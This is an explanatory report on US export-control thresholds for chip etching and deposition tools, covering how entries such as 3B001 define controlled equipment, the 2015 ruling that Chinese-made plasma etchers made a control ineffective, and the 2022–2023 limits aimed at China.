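# Export-control thresholds for chipmaking tools, and whether China's own tools already pass them

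## How chipmaking tools work and how an export control describes them

Export controls on chipmaking tools require a seller to get a government licence before shipping certain machines abroad. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes these rules and keeps the Commerce Control List, a catalogue of goods, software and technical knowledge. BIS describes machines on the list by measurable properties, such as how deep and narrow a hole an etching tool can cut. The limit it sets on such a property is a control threshold. A tool passes the threshold if it falls inside the controlled range, whether the limit is a minimum or a maximum. Since October 2022, BIS has used these thresholds to hold back China's production of advanced chips, including the processors that train and run AI models.

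China's two largest toolmakers, AMEC and Naura, sell the same types of machine. If their machines already pass the thresholds and work well enough in a factory, refusing a licence to an American firm may do little more than narrow a Chinese chipmaker's choice of suppliers.

### One layer on one wafer

A chip factory builds hundreds of chips at once, layer by layer, on a wafer, which is a disc of silicon 300 mm across in modern plants. One layer might be an insulator with small holes that will later hold metal contacts.

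A deposition tool covers the wafer with a thin film of silicon dioxide. A coating machine spreads a light-sensitive material, the photoresist, over the film. A lithography tool then projects the pattern of holes onto the resist, and a developer washes away the resist wherever a hole should go. An etching tool removes the film wherever the resist is gone. Cleaning tools remove the remaining resist and etching residue, and inspection tools look for defects and check whether the holes are the right width and line up with the layer below. Another deposition tool fills the holes with metal, a polisher flattens the surface, and the cycle starts again.

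An advanced chip needs dozens of these cycles and about a thousand steps, so small failure rates compound. If each of 1,000 steps ruined 0.01% of the chips, about 90% would work at the end. If each ruined 0.1%, only about 37% would. Engineers call the share of chips that work the yield. To protect it, a factory puts a new tool through qualification, a long trial on one particular step, before using it in production.

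### Etching and deposition

Most etching in modern chipmaking uses a plasma. Inside a vacuum chamber, radio-frequency power breaks up a low-pressure gas into charged ions and radicals, which are particles with an unpaired electron that react readily with the wafer. An electric field drives the ions straight down. This directional, or anisotropic, etching produces the vertical walls that contact holes need. The radicals are uncharged, so they drift in all directions and etch sideways as well as down. Factories use this non-directional, or isotropic, etching to hollow out a layer buried under another.

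One measure of how hard an etch is is its aspect ratio, the depth of a hole divided by its width. A hole 100 nm wide and 3,000 nm deep has an aspect ratio of 30:1. As a hole deepens, fewer ions reach the bottom, spent gas has to leave through the same narrow opening that fresh gas enters, and ions that arrive slightly off vertical hit the walls and bow them outwards. Toolmakers counter this by pulsing the power and by switching gases within a fraction of a second, so that the machine can alternate between etching the bottom of the hole and protecting its walls. They also hold the wafer on an electrostatic chuck, a plate whose temperature engineers can adjust zone by zone. *The Commerce Control List*, in the eCFR (the US government's online edition of federal regulations), includes all three features as parameters.

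Selectivity is how much faster an etch removes one material than another. At 100:1, an etch that removes 20 nm of silicon-germanium also removes 0.2 nm of the neighbouring silicon. At 10:1 it would remove up to 2 nm, which is far too much when the silicon is a sheet 5 or 6 nm thick with both faces exposed.

Deposition tools work in three main ways. In physical vapour deposition, the machine knocks atoms off a solid block of metal, and they land on the wafer. The atoms travel in roughly straight lines, so the film in a narrow hole is thick at the rim and thin at the bottom. In chemical vapour deposition, gases react at the wafer's surface to form a solid film, which reaches into corners better. Atomic layer deposition feeds in two gases alternately, and each reacts only until it has covered the surface. One round adds about 0.1 nm, so a 5 nm film takes about 50 rounds. This is slow, but the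 film is nearly as thick at the bottom of a deep hole as at the top.

### Why newer chips need more of both

For decades chipmakers improved chips mainly by printing smaller flat patterns, and the lithography tool determined how fast they could do it. Much of the improvement since then has come from building structures upwards.

The transistors in logic chips, the kind that compute, were originally flat (planar). The first non-planar design was a thin upright fin of silicon with the gate wrapped over three sides, and the next was a stack of silicon sheets with the gate all the way around each one. To make the stack, a factory grows alternating layers of silicon and silicon-germanium, then etches out the silicon-germanium from the side. The 100:1 selectivity applies to this etch. The factory then has to coat every face of the suspended silicon sheets.

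Memory chips have gone further. NAND flash, which keeps data without power, stacks memory cells in layers, with holes running down through the whole stack. With 128 layers of roughly 50 nm each, the stack is about 6.4 µm high, and a hole 100 nm wide through it has an aspect ratio of about 64:1. DRAM, a computer's working memory, stores each bit as charge in a tall, thin capacitor that needs an even coating from top to bottom. In high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked DRAM that AI processors need, vertical metal-filled holes called through-silicon vias connect the chips, and etching tools have to cut these holes too.

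Chinese factories also want good etching and deposition tools because they cannot buy extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns in one exposure. They have to make fine lines with older machines by repeated patterning. For example, an older machine might print lines 80 nm apart. A deposition tool coats the lines with an even film, a directional etch removes the film from the tops of the lines and the floor between them, and another etch removes the original lines. This leaves two thin walls for every original line, now 40 nm apart. A second round reduces the spacing to 20 nm. Each round adds a deposition and at least two etches, and because the film's thickness determines where the new lines stand, an uneven film misplaces them.

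### The parts of an entry

The specimen in BIS's guide to the list gives the standard layout: a heading, the reasons for control, the countries to which each reason applies, the licence exceptions, and then the items. For chipmaking tools the central entry is 3B001. The 3 stands for electronics and the B for test, inspection and production equipment. Its paragraph c covers etching, and sub-paragraph c.4 is short enough to take apart. According to the eCFR, it covers equipment "designed for" etching through-silicon vias that has all of these properties:

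- a silicon etch rate above 7 µm per minute;
- a variation in etch depth across the wafer of 2% or less;
- an aspect ratio of 10:1 or more.

A via 5 µm wide and 50 µm deep has that 10:1 ratio, and at the stated speed a tool would cut it in about seven minutes. "All of the following" means that a tool must meet every condition to fall under the paragraph, so a tool that cuts deeper vias, at 12:1, but manages only 6 µm per minute falls outside it. Other paragraphs use "any of the following", so meeting one condition is enough. Each condition in an "all" paragraph narrows the control, and evidence that a Chinese tool reaches the headline number does not show that it meets the other conditions.

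This paragraph is also unusual because it includes speed and evenness, which affect a factory's costs and yield. Many others name only a feature the tool can make, a piece of hardware it contains, or the temperature and chemicals of a process. Hardware can be checked against a specification sheet, but the shape of a finished hole depends on the process recipe and the test wafer as well as the machine. For most Chinese tools, the only published figure comes from the maker.

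Whether a control covers tools "capable of" a process or "designed for" it matters as much as the numbers, and the current list uses both phrases. In the October 2022 controls, one paragraph covered chemical vapour deposition tools "capable of" filling holes with cobalt or tungsten to a stated quality, as BIS recounts in *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). A commenter objected that this included tools for older chips. The paragraph now covers equipment "designed for" cobalt filling or for one selective way of growing tungsten. Under "capable of", an exporter has to classify a tool by the most it can do, even if the maker never advertised it. Under "designed for", the maker's purpose counts, and design documents and sales literature are evidence of that purpose.

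A third phrase, "specially designed", applies mostly to parts. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Definitions of Terms*, an item is specially designed if its development gave it properties "peculiarly responsible" for reaching the controlled level of performance, or if it is a part for use in a listed machine. The definition exempts screws, washers and other fasteners, along with parts that do the same job in uncontrolled products already in production.

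Notes to the control adjust its scope. One confirms that the etching paragraphs cover both step-by-step and continuous etching. Another sets silicon-germanium with at least 30% germanium as the test material for selectivity. Without a set material, two laboratories could report different ratios for the same machine.

For c.4 and most of the other etching and deposition paragraphs, the rule in the eCFR requires a licence for any shipment to or within Macau or "Country Group D:5", the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. The rule applies whoever the buyer is, unlike the Entity List, which names particular organisations. Firms exporting from certain allied countries are exempt, and so are firms in a country with equivalent controls, which BIS defines as listing the same item and applying the same licence review policy.

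A sale that requires a licence can still go ahead if officials approve it. How often they refuse depends on the licence policy, the standard by which they judge applications. Under a "presumption of denial" they refuse unless the applicant gives them a strong reason not to, while under "case-by-case review" they weigh each sale. BIS can change the policy without changing any threshold, as it did for AI chips in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which moved sales to China of Nvidia's H200 processor and its equivalents from presumed denial to case-by-case review.

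A tool that meets none of the thresholds in 3B001 is still on the list. It may fall under 3B993, which sets further limits, or 3B991, which covers much ordinary chipmaking equipment. 3B991 carries only an anti-terrorism control, which by itself requires no licence for China.

### Which chips count as advanced

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also controls tools according to the factory they are going to. A machine that needs no licence for China in general can need one if the exporter knows the buyer's plant makes "advanced-node" chips. BIS's August 2026 text defines these as logic chips at the 16/14 nm node or below, or with non-planar transistors of any size; NAND chips with 128 layers or more; and DRAM chips that meet any one of three tests.

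The logic test has two criteria because node names no longer correspond to any measurement. *The Node Is Nonsense* explains that gate length, on which the names were once based, is no longer the most important feature, and reports a proposal to use the distances between neighbouring gates and between neighbouring wires instead. BIS kept the node name but tied it to a figure in a 2016 industry roadmap. The non-planar criterion can be checked without the roadmap, because a cross-section under an electron microscope shows the transistor's shape.

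BIS has rewritten the DRAM test twice, and the version many accounts still give, "18 nm half-pitch or less", has been out of date since December 2024. Half-pitch is half the distance from one repeated feature to the next.

| Rule issued | A DRAM chip is advanced-node if it has |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | a half-pitch of 18 nm or less |
| December 2024 | a cell area below 0.0019 µm², or a density above 0.288 gigabits per mm² |
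| January 2025 | a cell area below 0.0026 µm², or a density above 0.20 gigabits per mm², or more than 3,000 through-silicon vias per die |

BIS gave its reasons for the first rewriting in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). A factory could fit more memory into the same area by using a more compact cell or stacking chips, without reducing the half-pitch, and the old test did not capture HBM at all. A density test does capture it because BIS divides the capacity of the whole stack by its footprint, so a stack of eight chips has eight times the density of one chip.

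The new numbers defined "advanced" too strictly. BIS had taken them from the roadmap's model of an 18 nm chip. DRAM designers commonly fit a cell into six times the square of the half-pitch, which at 18 nm is 1,944 square nanometres, or 0.00194 µm². DRAM makers name their generations after a half-pitch, as Hertz (2021) notes in *Micron Unveils 1α DRAM Process Node*, but they use letters (1x, 1y, 1z) instead of exact figures. Real cells are larger than these names imply. Jeongdong Choe, of the chip-analysis firm TechInsights, put the cell of Samsung's 1y generation at 0.0023 µm² and that of Micron's at 0.0024 µm². Both are too large to have been covered by the cell-area limit of December 2024, but the present limit covers them.

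Six weeks later BIS conceded the point in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). It said that the roadmap relied on a theoretical model, replaced the figures with ones from actual production, and added the via count to make sure the definition covered every chip it intended to include. It also acknowledged that the change would bring in DRAM plants that the December definition had missed. By the same six-times formula, the limit of 0.0026 µm² corresponds to a half-pitch of almost 21 nm.

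### The toolmakers, and whom the thresholds bind

Applied Materials and Lam Research of the United States and Tokyo Electron of Japan dominate the world market for etching and deposition tools. ASM International, a Dutch firm, is strong in atomic layer deposition, and KLA of the United States leads in inspection. Another Dutch firm, ASML, makes the most advanced lithography machines.

AMEC, or Advanced Micro-Fabrication Equipment, is a Shanghai company that Gerald Yin founded in 2004 after a career at American firms including Lam and Applied Materials. It mainly makes plasma etchers and has been adding deposition tools. Naura, a state-controlled group in Beijing, has the widest range of any Chinese toolmaker, from etching and deposition tools to furnaces and cleaning equipment. Smaller Chinese firms specialise, such as Piotech in deposition and ACM Research's Shanghai subsidiary in cleaning.

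The thresholds apply to exporters, so AMEC needs no American permission to design or build an etcher that passes one. Selling it, however, might require a licence. In the December 2024 rule, BIS extended its authority to foreign-made tools that contain a chip produced with American equipment, and the licence requirement covers transfers within China as well as shipments to it. Read literally, that could cover a Chinese tool sold to a Chinese factory, though Washington has little means of enforcing the requirement on such a sale.

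The rules constrain Chinese toolmakers more through their suppliers and staff. An American company needs a licence to sell them any item on the control list if the item is for making tools described in several entries, including 3B993. In its May 2024 text, BIS also limited what "US persons", including American citizens working abroad, may do to support deliveries in China of tools that meet the 3B001 parameters, even if the tools are outside US jurisdiction.

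A Chinese tool that passes a threshold therefore matters mainly as evidence of whether the control still works. In legal terms, an item has foreign availability when buyers can get it from a source outside US control, in enough quantity and of comparable quality to make the control ineffective. Companies objected to the October 2022 rules on this ground, and in its 2023 reply BIS invited the public to report any change in foreign availability since then. The idea is also part of licence policy. For one group of Chinese companies on the Entity List, BIS reviews applications case by case when a foreign-made item outside the licence requirement performs the same function, unless a company's own listing sets a different policy.

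## 2015: the United States drops an etching control because China makes the tool

BIS has formally ruled only once on whether a Chinese-made tool passes one of its thresholds. In February 2015 it found that China already made directional plasma etchers of the kind American firms needed a licence to sell there, and that these were good enough and numerous enough to make the control ineffective. The control was off the list by September 2016. The test BIS used is still in its regulations, although the law behind it has changed.

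### The old limits

Before the case, paragraph c of entry 3B001 covered equipment for anisotropic, or directional, plasma dry etching. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Notice of Foreign Availability Assessment* (2014), a tool fell under the paragraph if it met two conditions:

- its maker had designed or optimised it to produce critical dimensions of 65 nm or less;
- its within-wafer non-uniformity was 10% or less at three standard deviations, with an edge exclusion of 2 mm or less.

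A critical dimension is the width of the finest line or gap that a process has to reproduce accurately. Non-uniformity is how much the result varies across one wafer. If an etcher cuts trenches with an average depth of 300 nm, three standard deviations can be at most 30 nm, so nearly all the trenches will be between 270 and 330 nm deep if the errors follow a bell curve. The edge exclusion is the outer ring of the wafer that engineers leave out of the measurement. Plasma is hardest to keep even near the rim, so excluding a wider ring improves the same machine's measured uniformity. A 2 mm ring covers less than 3% of the area of a 300 mm wafer.

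The paragraph had no condition on aspect ratio or selectivity. It suited flat chips, where line width was the main difficulty, and even for those it was old, because Intel had been selling processors at the 65 nm node since 2006. It also had no lower bound, so an etcher that could just manage 65 nm lines was legally the same item as the best machine Lam or Applied Materials could build. This mattered a great deal when BIS asked whether China could get "the item" elsewhere.

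### SEMI's claim

Semiconductor Equipment and Materials International (SEMI) is a trade association for companies that supply chip factories. On 16 July 2014 it asserted to BIS that Chinese firms were making etchers comparable to those controlled under 3B001.c, in large enough quantities to make the American control ineffective.

SEMI complained that American toolmakers were at a commercial disadvantage because they needed a licence to sell these etchers to China and foreign competitors did not face the same rules. In Semiconductor Digest's *SEMI wins semiconductor etch equipment export control ruling*, the association described this as an uneven playing field and said that its petition followed years of discussion.

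BIS decided that SEMI had enough evidence to justify an assessment and opened one on 8 September 2014. According to SEMI, it was the first in more than 20 years. The public had 15 days to comment. BIS asked for the names of Chinese makers and their models, and for production, sales and export figures. It also asked for any tests of Chinese etchers that had reached the United States, and for estimates of what the control was costing American companies.

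### The test for foreign availability

The idea is much older than China's etchers. The U.S. Congress put a version of it into a 1977 law, for goods that buyers could get abroad "in significant quantities and comparable in quality" to American ones. In 2014 the governing statute was the Export Administration Act of 1979, and BIS applied it through Part 768 of its regulations. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria*, a claim has to meet all four of these criteria:

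| Criterion | Definition, for a country such as China | Examples of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Available in fact | The country makes the item or can get it from a third country | Sales receipts, contracts, an eyewitness report of the tool running |
| Non-US source | The supplier is outside US jurisdiction | A list of components and where they come from |
| Sufficient quantity | There is enough to meet the country's military needs | Serial production, stocks, spare factory capacity |
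| Comparable quality | The item has the characteristics in the control list and is alike in function, technical approach, performance, maintainability and service life | A sample, a user's records, an independent laboratory's comparison |

BIS usually wants several kinds of evidence for each criterion. If the evidence is good enough, BIS recommends finding the control ineffective. For China, this means the control no longer keeps out items that would contribute significantly to the country's military potential.

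The quantity criterion is easier to meet than it sounds because Part 768 measures supply against military needs alone. A modest number of etchers could equip the factories that make chips for a country's radars and missiles, while a commercial memory industry or a large programme to make AI processors needs far more. The quality criterion is stricter, because a foreign tool that matches every number in the list entry can still fail if it wears out sooner than the American one or is harder to maintain.

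Even after a positive finding, the President can keep the control through a National Security Override. The override lasts six months and can be extended by up to a year, and during that time the government must negotiate with the source country to end the supply. If the talks fail, BIS lifts the control. The procedure makes sense when the supplier is in a friendly third country, but in SEMI's case Washington would have had to ask Beijing to stop a Chinese company from selling to Chinese factories.

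### What BIS saw in China

BIS met with other agencies, took evidence from exporters and sent people to China. According to its determination in the Federal Register (2015), they visited a producer whose etching equipment met the 3B001.c parameters. They also visited a foundry (a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs) that was using a Chinese-made etcher. The Under Secretary for Industry and Security then determined that the equipment met all four criteria, and BIS published the finding on 9 February 2015.

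BIS named neither company, but the toolmaker was probably AMEC. In its statement that week, SEMI named AMEC as a member whose cooperation "helped validate the foreign availability assertion" and mentioned no other Chinese toolmaker. SEMI did not say that BIS had visited AMEC, so the identification is an inference. The finding let American rivals sell more freely in AMEC's home market, but AMEC may have helped because official recognition that China made comparable etchers mattered more to a ten-year-old company than whatever protection the American control gave it.

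The published determination contains very little evidence. The gaps are easier to see if one looks separately at the tool's performance, its quality in use and the quantity its maker can supply.

BIS stated that the producer's equipment met the two performance limits but gave no line widths or uniformity figures, so readers cannot check the claim from the notice alone.

Quality in use means that a tool runs in production for months, at a yield the factory accepts and without too many breakdowns. BIS's evidence for this was the foundry visit, which is stronger than a brochure because a factory risks its own wafers when it puts a tool into production. But the visit covered only one foundry, and BIS did not report what the etcher was used for, how long it had been there or how it compared with an American machine on the same step. BIS also did not state that this etcher met the 3B001.c limits.

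BIS concluded that the supply of etchers was sufficient but published no estimate of how many China was making or how many its military needed.

A toolmaker can reach a specification on test wafers in its own laboratory years before a factory uses the tool to make chips for sale. Even a tool that works well in a factory can be scarce if its maker cannot build enough units or spare the engineers to install and maintain them.

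A Chinese toolmaker may depend on American parts, which complicates the non-US source criterion. BIS invites claimants under Part 768 to list the US-controlled parts in a foreign tool and their value, but it did not discuss parts in its 2015 determination. AMEC was then a "validated end user", a company BIS had vetted in advance to receive specified American goods without a separate licence for each shipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Amendments to Existing Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2015) revised that authorisation in October. How far AMEC's etchers relied on these imports is not public. If they relied on them heavily, China's supply of etchers depended partly on Washington continuing to allow those exports.

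### From licence exception to repeal

BIS could not simply delete the paragraph, because the control implemented a commitment under the Wassenaar Arrangement. The arrangement's members, 41 governments at the time, agree by consensus on a common list of weapons and dual-use goods to control. BIS therefore sent the State Department a proposal to remove the etching control from that list, and relaxed its own rule in the meantime.

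On 21 May 2015, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2014 Plenary Agreements Implementation and Country Policy Amendments* (2015) made the etchers eligible for Licence Exception CIV, which let American firms sell to civilian buyers in China, for civilian use, without applying for a licence. The exception also covered software and technology, including know-how, for developing and producing the etchers.

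In December 2015, Wassenaar members agreed to drop the control. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016) removed paragraph c from the American list on 20 September 2016, citing the foreign availability determination. An older control on plasma-enhanced chemical vapour deposition tools, in paragraph d, had also lapsed. From then until October 2022, the list set technical limits for a few specialised machines that grow crystal layers, but none that required a licence to export an ordinary etching or deposition tool to China as a whole.

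For lithography, Wassenaar members had lowered one limit from a feature size of 95 nm to 45 nm, in changes that BIS adopted in May 2015. This released older machines and kept the control on newer ones. They could have lowered the 65 nm etching limit in the same way. Under Part 768, a positive finding extends to similar equipment that is less capable than the item BIS examined, but not to more capable equipment. Repealing the whole etching paragraph released both. American firms could now sell China their most advanced etchers, including those for fin transistors and deep memory holes, because of a finding about tools that met a 65 nm limit. BIS's determination did not address whether Chinese firms could match these advanced etchers.

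American toolmakers gained the most. In SEMI's statement, Randhir Thakur, who ran the chip-equipment business at Applied Materials, called the decision "a big victory" for the US equipment sector.

### The law since 2018

Congress replaced the 1979 Act with the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under the United States Code's *Export Control Reform* (2019), the Commerce Secretary must establish a process for assessing whether a foreign item is comparable in quality to a controlled one and available in sufficient quantities to make the control ineffective. The process must include "a mechanism to address that disparity". The clause sets no deadline and does not specify whether the mechanism should lift the control or try to cut off the foreign supply. A separate statement of policy says that unilateral controls on items widely available abroad are generally less effective, and that the government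 should limit them to protecting specific national security and foreign policy interests. Neither provision requires BIS to remove a control.

Part 768 has outlasted the 1979 Act it was written for. A transition clause in the United States Code keeps regulations made under that Act in force until the government changes or revokes them, and in June 2026 Part 768 still cited the Act as its authority. Some of its provisions are also out of date. Its list of "controlled countries" includes Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which are now NATO members, and it refers proposals to lift controls to COCOM, the Cold War body that Wassenaar replaced.

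A company could still file a claim like SEMI's. If BIS accepted it, the Secretary would have four months to decide. A company that has just been denied a licence can also claim foreign availability for that one sale within 90 days. If it wins, BIS approves only the items and quantities in the claim. But Part 768 applies only to controls that BIS imposes for national security. If BIS also controls an item for foreign policy reasons, the exporter can win its claim and still need a licence.

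The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does not appear to have opened an assessment of any company's claim about chipmaking tools since 2015. BIS must publish a notice whenever it opens one, and in April 2024 the programme page of its Office of Technology Evaluation listed only the two notices from the etching case. Companies may still have filed claims that BIS rejected before opening an assessment, since those would not have led to a notice.

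The industry has instead made the argument in comments on proposed and newly issued rules. When BIS was considering controls on "foundational" technology, SEMI argued that most chipmaking technology was widely available outside the United States and that American controls alone were unlikely to stop its spread. BIS can answer such a comment in a few sentences, without visiting a factory or making a formal finding. Replying in 2023 to objections to the October 2022 rules, it said that the newer tools came only from Wassenaar members. China is not a member, so if BIS was right, there was no Chinese-made equivalent for inspectors to visit, and SEMI's 2014 argument no longer applied.

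## 2022 and 2023: new limits on etching and deposition tools

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to limit ordinary chipmaking tools again on 7 October 2022, six years after it dropped the control on plasma etchers. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) created entry 3B090, which required a licence to send eleven kinds of deposition tool to China but did not cover etchers. A year later BIS abolished 3B090, moved most of its contents into 3B001 and added limits on etchers.

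### Entry 3B090 and the gap it left

Ten of the eleven paragraphs concerned a chip's lowest and finest wires and the metal contacts that connect transistors to the wiring. The other concerned the metal in the transistor's gate. In its October 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security said that contacts and low wires had become so small that they limited the performance of the transistors they supply.

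A narrow contact has high resistance, and part of its width is taken up by a lining that helps the metal stick and keeps it out of the surrounding insulator. If a hole 15 nm across has a lining 3 nm thick, the metal core is 9 nm across and fills only 36% of the hole's area. Several of the 3B090 tools make the lining thinner, leave it out, or use a metal such as cobalt that needs less of it.

BIS applied a presumption of denial to license applications for these tools, except those for plants in China owned by companies from the United States or certain allied countries, which it reviewed case by case. It expected the new entry to add only about 50 applications a year.

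American etchers stayed in 3B991, so whether a sale needed a licence usually depended on what the buyer's plant made. The seller needed a licence if it knew the plant made advanced-node chips, or if it did not know what the plant made. It could ship even its best etcher without a licence to a plant it knew made only older chips.

One commenter warned that Chinese foundries might resell tools, or a whole production line, to a company making military products, and doubted that Washington could control tools once they reached China. BIS replied that such transfers already needed its permission and that toolmakers usually keep staff on site. A country-wide control addresses this risk better, because the seller needs a licence before the tool ships, whatever the buyer says about its plant.

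The October 2023 rule took effect on 17 November. It gave 3B001 four etching limits and sixteen deposition paragraphs, as well as limits on some lithography machines and on tools for annealing, cleaning and growing silicon crystal layers. The limits applied to every country under a US arms embargo. According to BIS, factories used the newly added tools, "with limited exceptions", only to make logic chips with non-planar transistors or at the 16/14 nm node and below.

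### Four limits on etching

A tool falls under one of the 2023 etching paragraphs if it meets every condition in the right-hand column.

| Paragraph of 3B001 | Kind of etcher | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| c.1.a | Isotropic (non-directional), dry | A largest silicon-germanium-to-silicon selectivity of 100:1 or more |
| c.1.b | Anisotropic (directional), for insulating materials | Can make features with an aspect ratio above 30:1 and a width at the top below 100 nm; at least one pulsed radio-frequency output; at least one gas valve that switches in under 300 milliseconds |
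| c.1.c | Anisotropic, dry, for any material | At least one pulsed radio-frequency output; at least one gas valve that switches in under 300 milliseconds; an electrostatic chuck with 20 or more separately controlled heating zones |
| c.2 | Wet chemical | A largest silicon-germanium-to-silicon selectivity of 100:1 or more |

The selectivity limits concern the etch that frees the silicon sheets in gate-all-around transistors, the newest design for logic chips. If a sheet is 50 nm wide, the etch has to travel 25 nm inwards from each side, and the silicon near the edges is exposed to the etching gas the whole time. At 100:1, the sheet's upper and lower faces each lose 0.25 nm. Together that is a tenth of a sheet 5 nm thick, so 100:1 is close to the lowest selectivity a factory could work with. The wet limit covers tools that do the same job with a liquid. In both paragraphs, "largest" means that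 a tool's best recipe determines whether it passes.

BIS justified its dry-etching limits by citing gate-all-around transistors and similar three-dimensional structures, but the limit in c.1.b fits memory chips better. NAND flash and DRAM depend on holes 30 times as deep as they are wide, and few insulating layers in logic chips are thick enough for such holes.

The limit applies to holes with an aspect ratio above 30:1 and a width below 100 nm, so a hole 100 nm wide and 3,000 nm deep falls just outside it. A 95 nm hole through 64 layers of NAND, at 50 nm per layer, is 3,200 nm deep and falls within it, with an aspect ratio of about 34:1. BIS counts NAND as advanced only if it has at least 128 layers, but a factory can build a 128-layer chip as two 64-layer stacks, etching the first before it adds the second. If BIS had set the limit at the depth of a single 128-layer hole, the rule would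 not have covered the tools for this method.

Fast valves matter most in atomic layer etching, which removes material in very thin steps. In each round, a gas reacts with the top layer of atoms, the machine pumps out the leftover gas, ions knock off the loosened layer, and the machine pumps out again. If each round removes 0.5 nm, a 20 nm etch takes 40 rounds. With four gas changes per round, the 160 changes take 48 seconds at 300 milliseconds each, or more than five minutes at two seconds each. Pulsed power lets engineers control how many ions reach the wafer, and how hard they hit it, at each stage.

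The heating zones in c.1.c help keep an etch even across the wafer. During many directional etches, a protective film builds up on the walls of a feature. Its thickness depends on temperature, so a cool patch on the wafer can produce lines of the wrong width. A chuck with three or four concentric rings can correct a difference between the centre and the edge, and one with 20 or more zones can also correct a patch on one side. The chuck condition narrows the paragraph considerably. Without it, BIS could also have caught etchers that cut deep trenches for motion sensors, which often combine pulsed power with fast gas switching.

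### Deposition: six of the sixteen paragraphs

The deposition limits are more varied, because a chip contains many films and each has its own chemistry.

| Paragraph of 3B001 | Equipment designed for | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| d.2 | Chemical vapour deposition of cobalt fill, or selective bottom-up chemical vapour deposition of tungsten fill | Narrow contacts with low resistance |
| d.5 | Plasma-enhanced deposition of carbon hard masks more than 100 nm thick with a stress below 450 megapascals | A mask that survives a long etch |
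| d.7 | Atomic layer deposition of tungsten to fill an entire interconnect, or in a channel less than 40 nm wide, below 500 °C | Metal in openings too narrow for ordinary filling |
| d.8 | Atomic layer deposition of titanium-aluminium carbide with a work function above 4.0 electronvolts, using more than one metal source, one of them for an aluminium compound, and a source vessel that runs above 30 °C | The gate metal that sets a transistor's switching voltage |
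| d.10 | Atomic layer or chemical vapour deposition of plasma-enhanced tungsten with fewer than 10¹⁹ fluorine atoms per cm³ | Purer tungsten in deep, narrow structures |
| d.15 | Void-free plasma-enhanced deposition of an insulator with a dielectric constant below 3.3, in gaps of less than 25 nm between metal lines, with an aspect ratio of 1:1 or more | Less interference and power loss between wires |

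In ordinary chemical vapour deposition, tungsten grows inwards from the walls of a hole and can leave a seam where the sides meet. Bottom-up growth starts on the metal at the bottom and rises, so it leaves no seam and the walls may need no lining. Atomic layer deposition also grows the film from the walls, but very evenly. To fill a channel 40 nm wide, the film has to grow 20 nm on each side, which takes about 200 cycles at 0.1 nm per cycle.

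A metal's work function is the energy an electron needs to leave it. In a transistor's gate, it affects the voltage at which the transistor switches on. Factories deposit the gate metal by atomic layer deposition because it has to be equally thick on every face of the fin or sheet. The 4.0-electronvolt figure in d.8 barely narrows the control, because silicon's conduction band lies about 4.05 electronvolts below the level of a free electron and useful gate metals rarely have a work function lower than that. The requirements for the film and the aluminium source exclude far more tools.

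The fluorine in tungsten films comes from tungsten hexafluoride, the gas factories normally use. The fluorine can attack nearby insulators and raise the resistance of a contact. Solid tungsten has about 6.3 × 10²² atoms per cm³, so the limit in d.10 allows about one fluorine atom for every 6,300 tungsten atoms.

The dielectric constant in d.15 measures how much charge builds up between neighbouring wires. Silicon dioxide has a constant of about 3.9, so a film below 3.3 reduces that charge by at least 15%, and the chip wastes less power. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained d.15 by referring to copper damascene wiring, in which a factory deposits the insulator first, then cuts trenches in it and fills them with copper. But d.15 describes the reverse order, in which the insulator fills the gaps between existing metal lines. Some newer wiring methods work that way, so the limit still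 has a use.

### Results, hardware and recipes

Limits on a tool's results, hardware and recipe fail in different ways. A limit on results, such as selectivity or fluorine content, is closest to what the chip needs, but engineers can change the results after the sale. Suppose an American firm ships a Chinese factory an etcher whose best selectivity is 90:1, so it needs no licence under c.1.a. If the factory's engineers later reach 110:1 with a different gas mixture, China will have a tool above the limit that was exported without a licence.

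The wet-etching limit could cover too many tools for a similar reason. Selectivity between silicon-germanium and silicon depends mostly on the liquid, so a general-purpose wet tool might reach 100:1 with the right mixture. In c.2, "designed for" applies only to wet chemical processing, so an exporter could not avoid the control by showing that it never meant the tool for gate-all-around chips.

Even the specified test material can vary, because 30% germanium is only a minimum. Alloys with more germanium generally etch faster, so a laboratory that uses a 40% alloy may report a higher ratio than one that uses a 30% alloy.

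None of the four etching paragraphs sets a requirement for speed, evenness or reliability. The limit that BIS dropped after 2015 did cover evenness, requiring that an etcher's results vary by no more than 10% across the wafer. Under c.1.a, an etcher that reaches 100:1 on one test wafer passes even if it is too slow for any factory to use.

Hardware limits are easier to check, but engineers can often get the same result with different parts. An etcher that has no fast valves but cuts 60:1 holes by chilling the wafer falls outside c.1.b. An etcher with 19 heating zones falls outside c.1.c even if it etches more evenly than one with 24.

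Hardware limits can also cover too many tools. Nothing in c.1.c requires the machine to make small features, so an etcher with all three parts needs a licence even if its maker built it for older chips. A valve that switches in 250 milliseconds also does not guarantee a fast process, because the gas in the chamber takes longer than that to clear.

The most detailed limits specify recipes. Paragraph d.4.c covers equipment that makes a metal contact in three steps while keeping the wafer in a vacuum or an inert gas between them. The machine first deposits titanium nitride or tungsten carbide from an organometallic compound, a molecule that joins a metal to carbon. It then deposits cobalt by sputtering, a form of physical vapour deposition, and finally adds more cobalt from an organometallic vapour. Each step has its own temperature limits, and the two cobalt steps also have pressure limits.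 The temperature limits exclude very little, since for two of the steps they run from 20 °C to 500 °C. Equipment that uses a titanium chloride gas in the first step is outside the paragraph, even if it makes an equally good contact.

The rules are so detailed that a small error can change what a paragraph covers. In the 2023 text, BIS set the upper pressure for sputtering copper in a neighbouring paragraph at 13.33 kilopascals instead of 13.33 pascals, and it corrected the unit the following April (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024). The mistake probably had no practical effect, because sputtering tools do not run at such high pressures.

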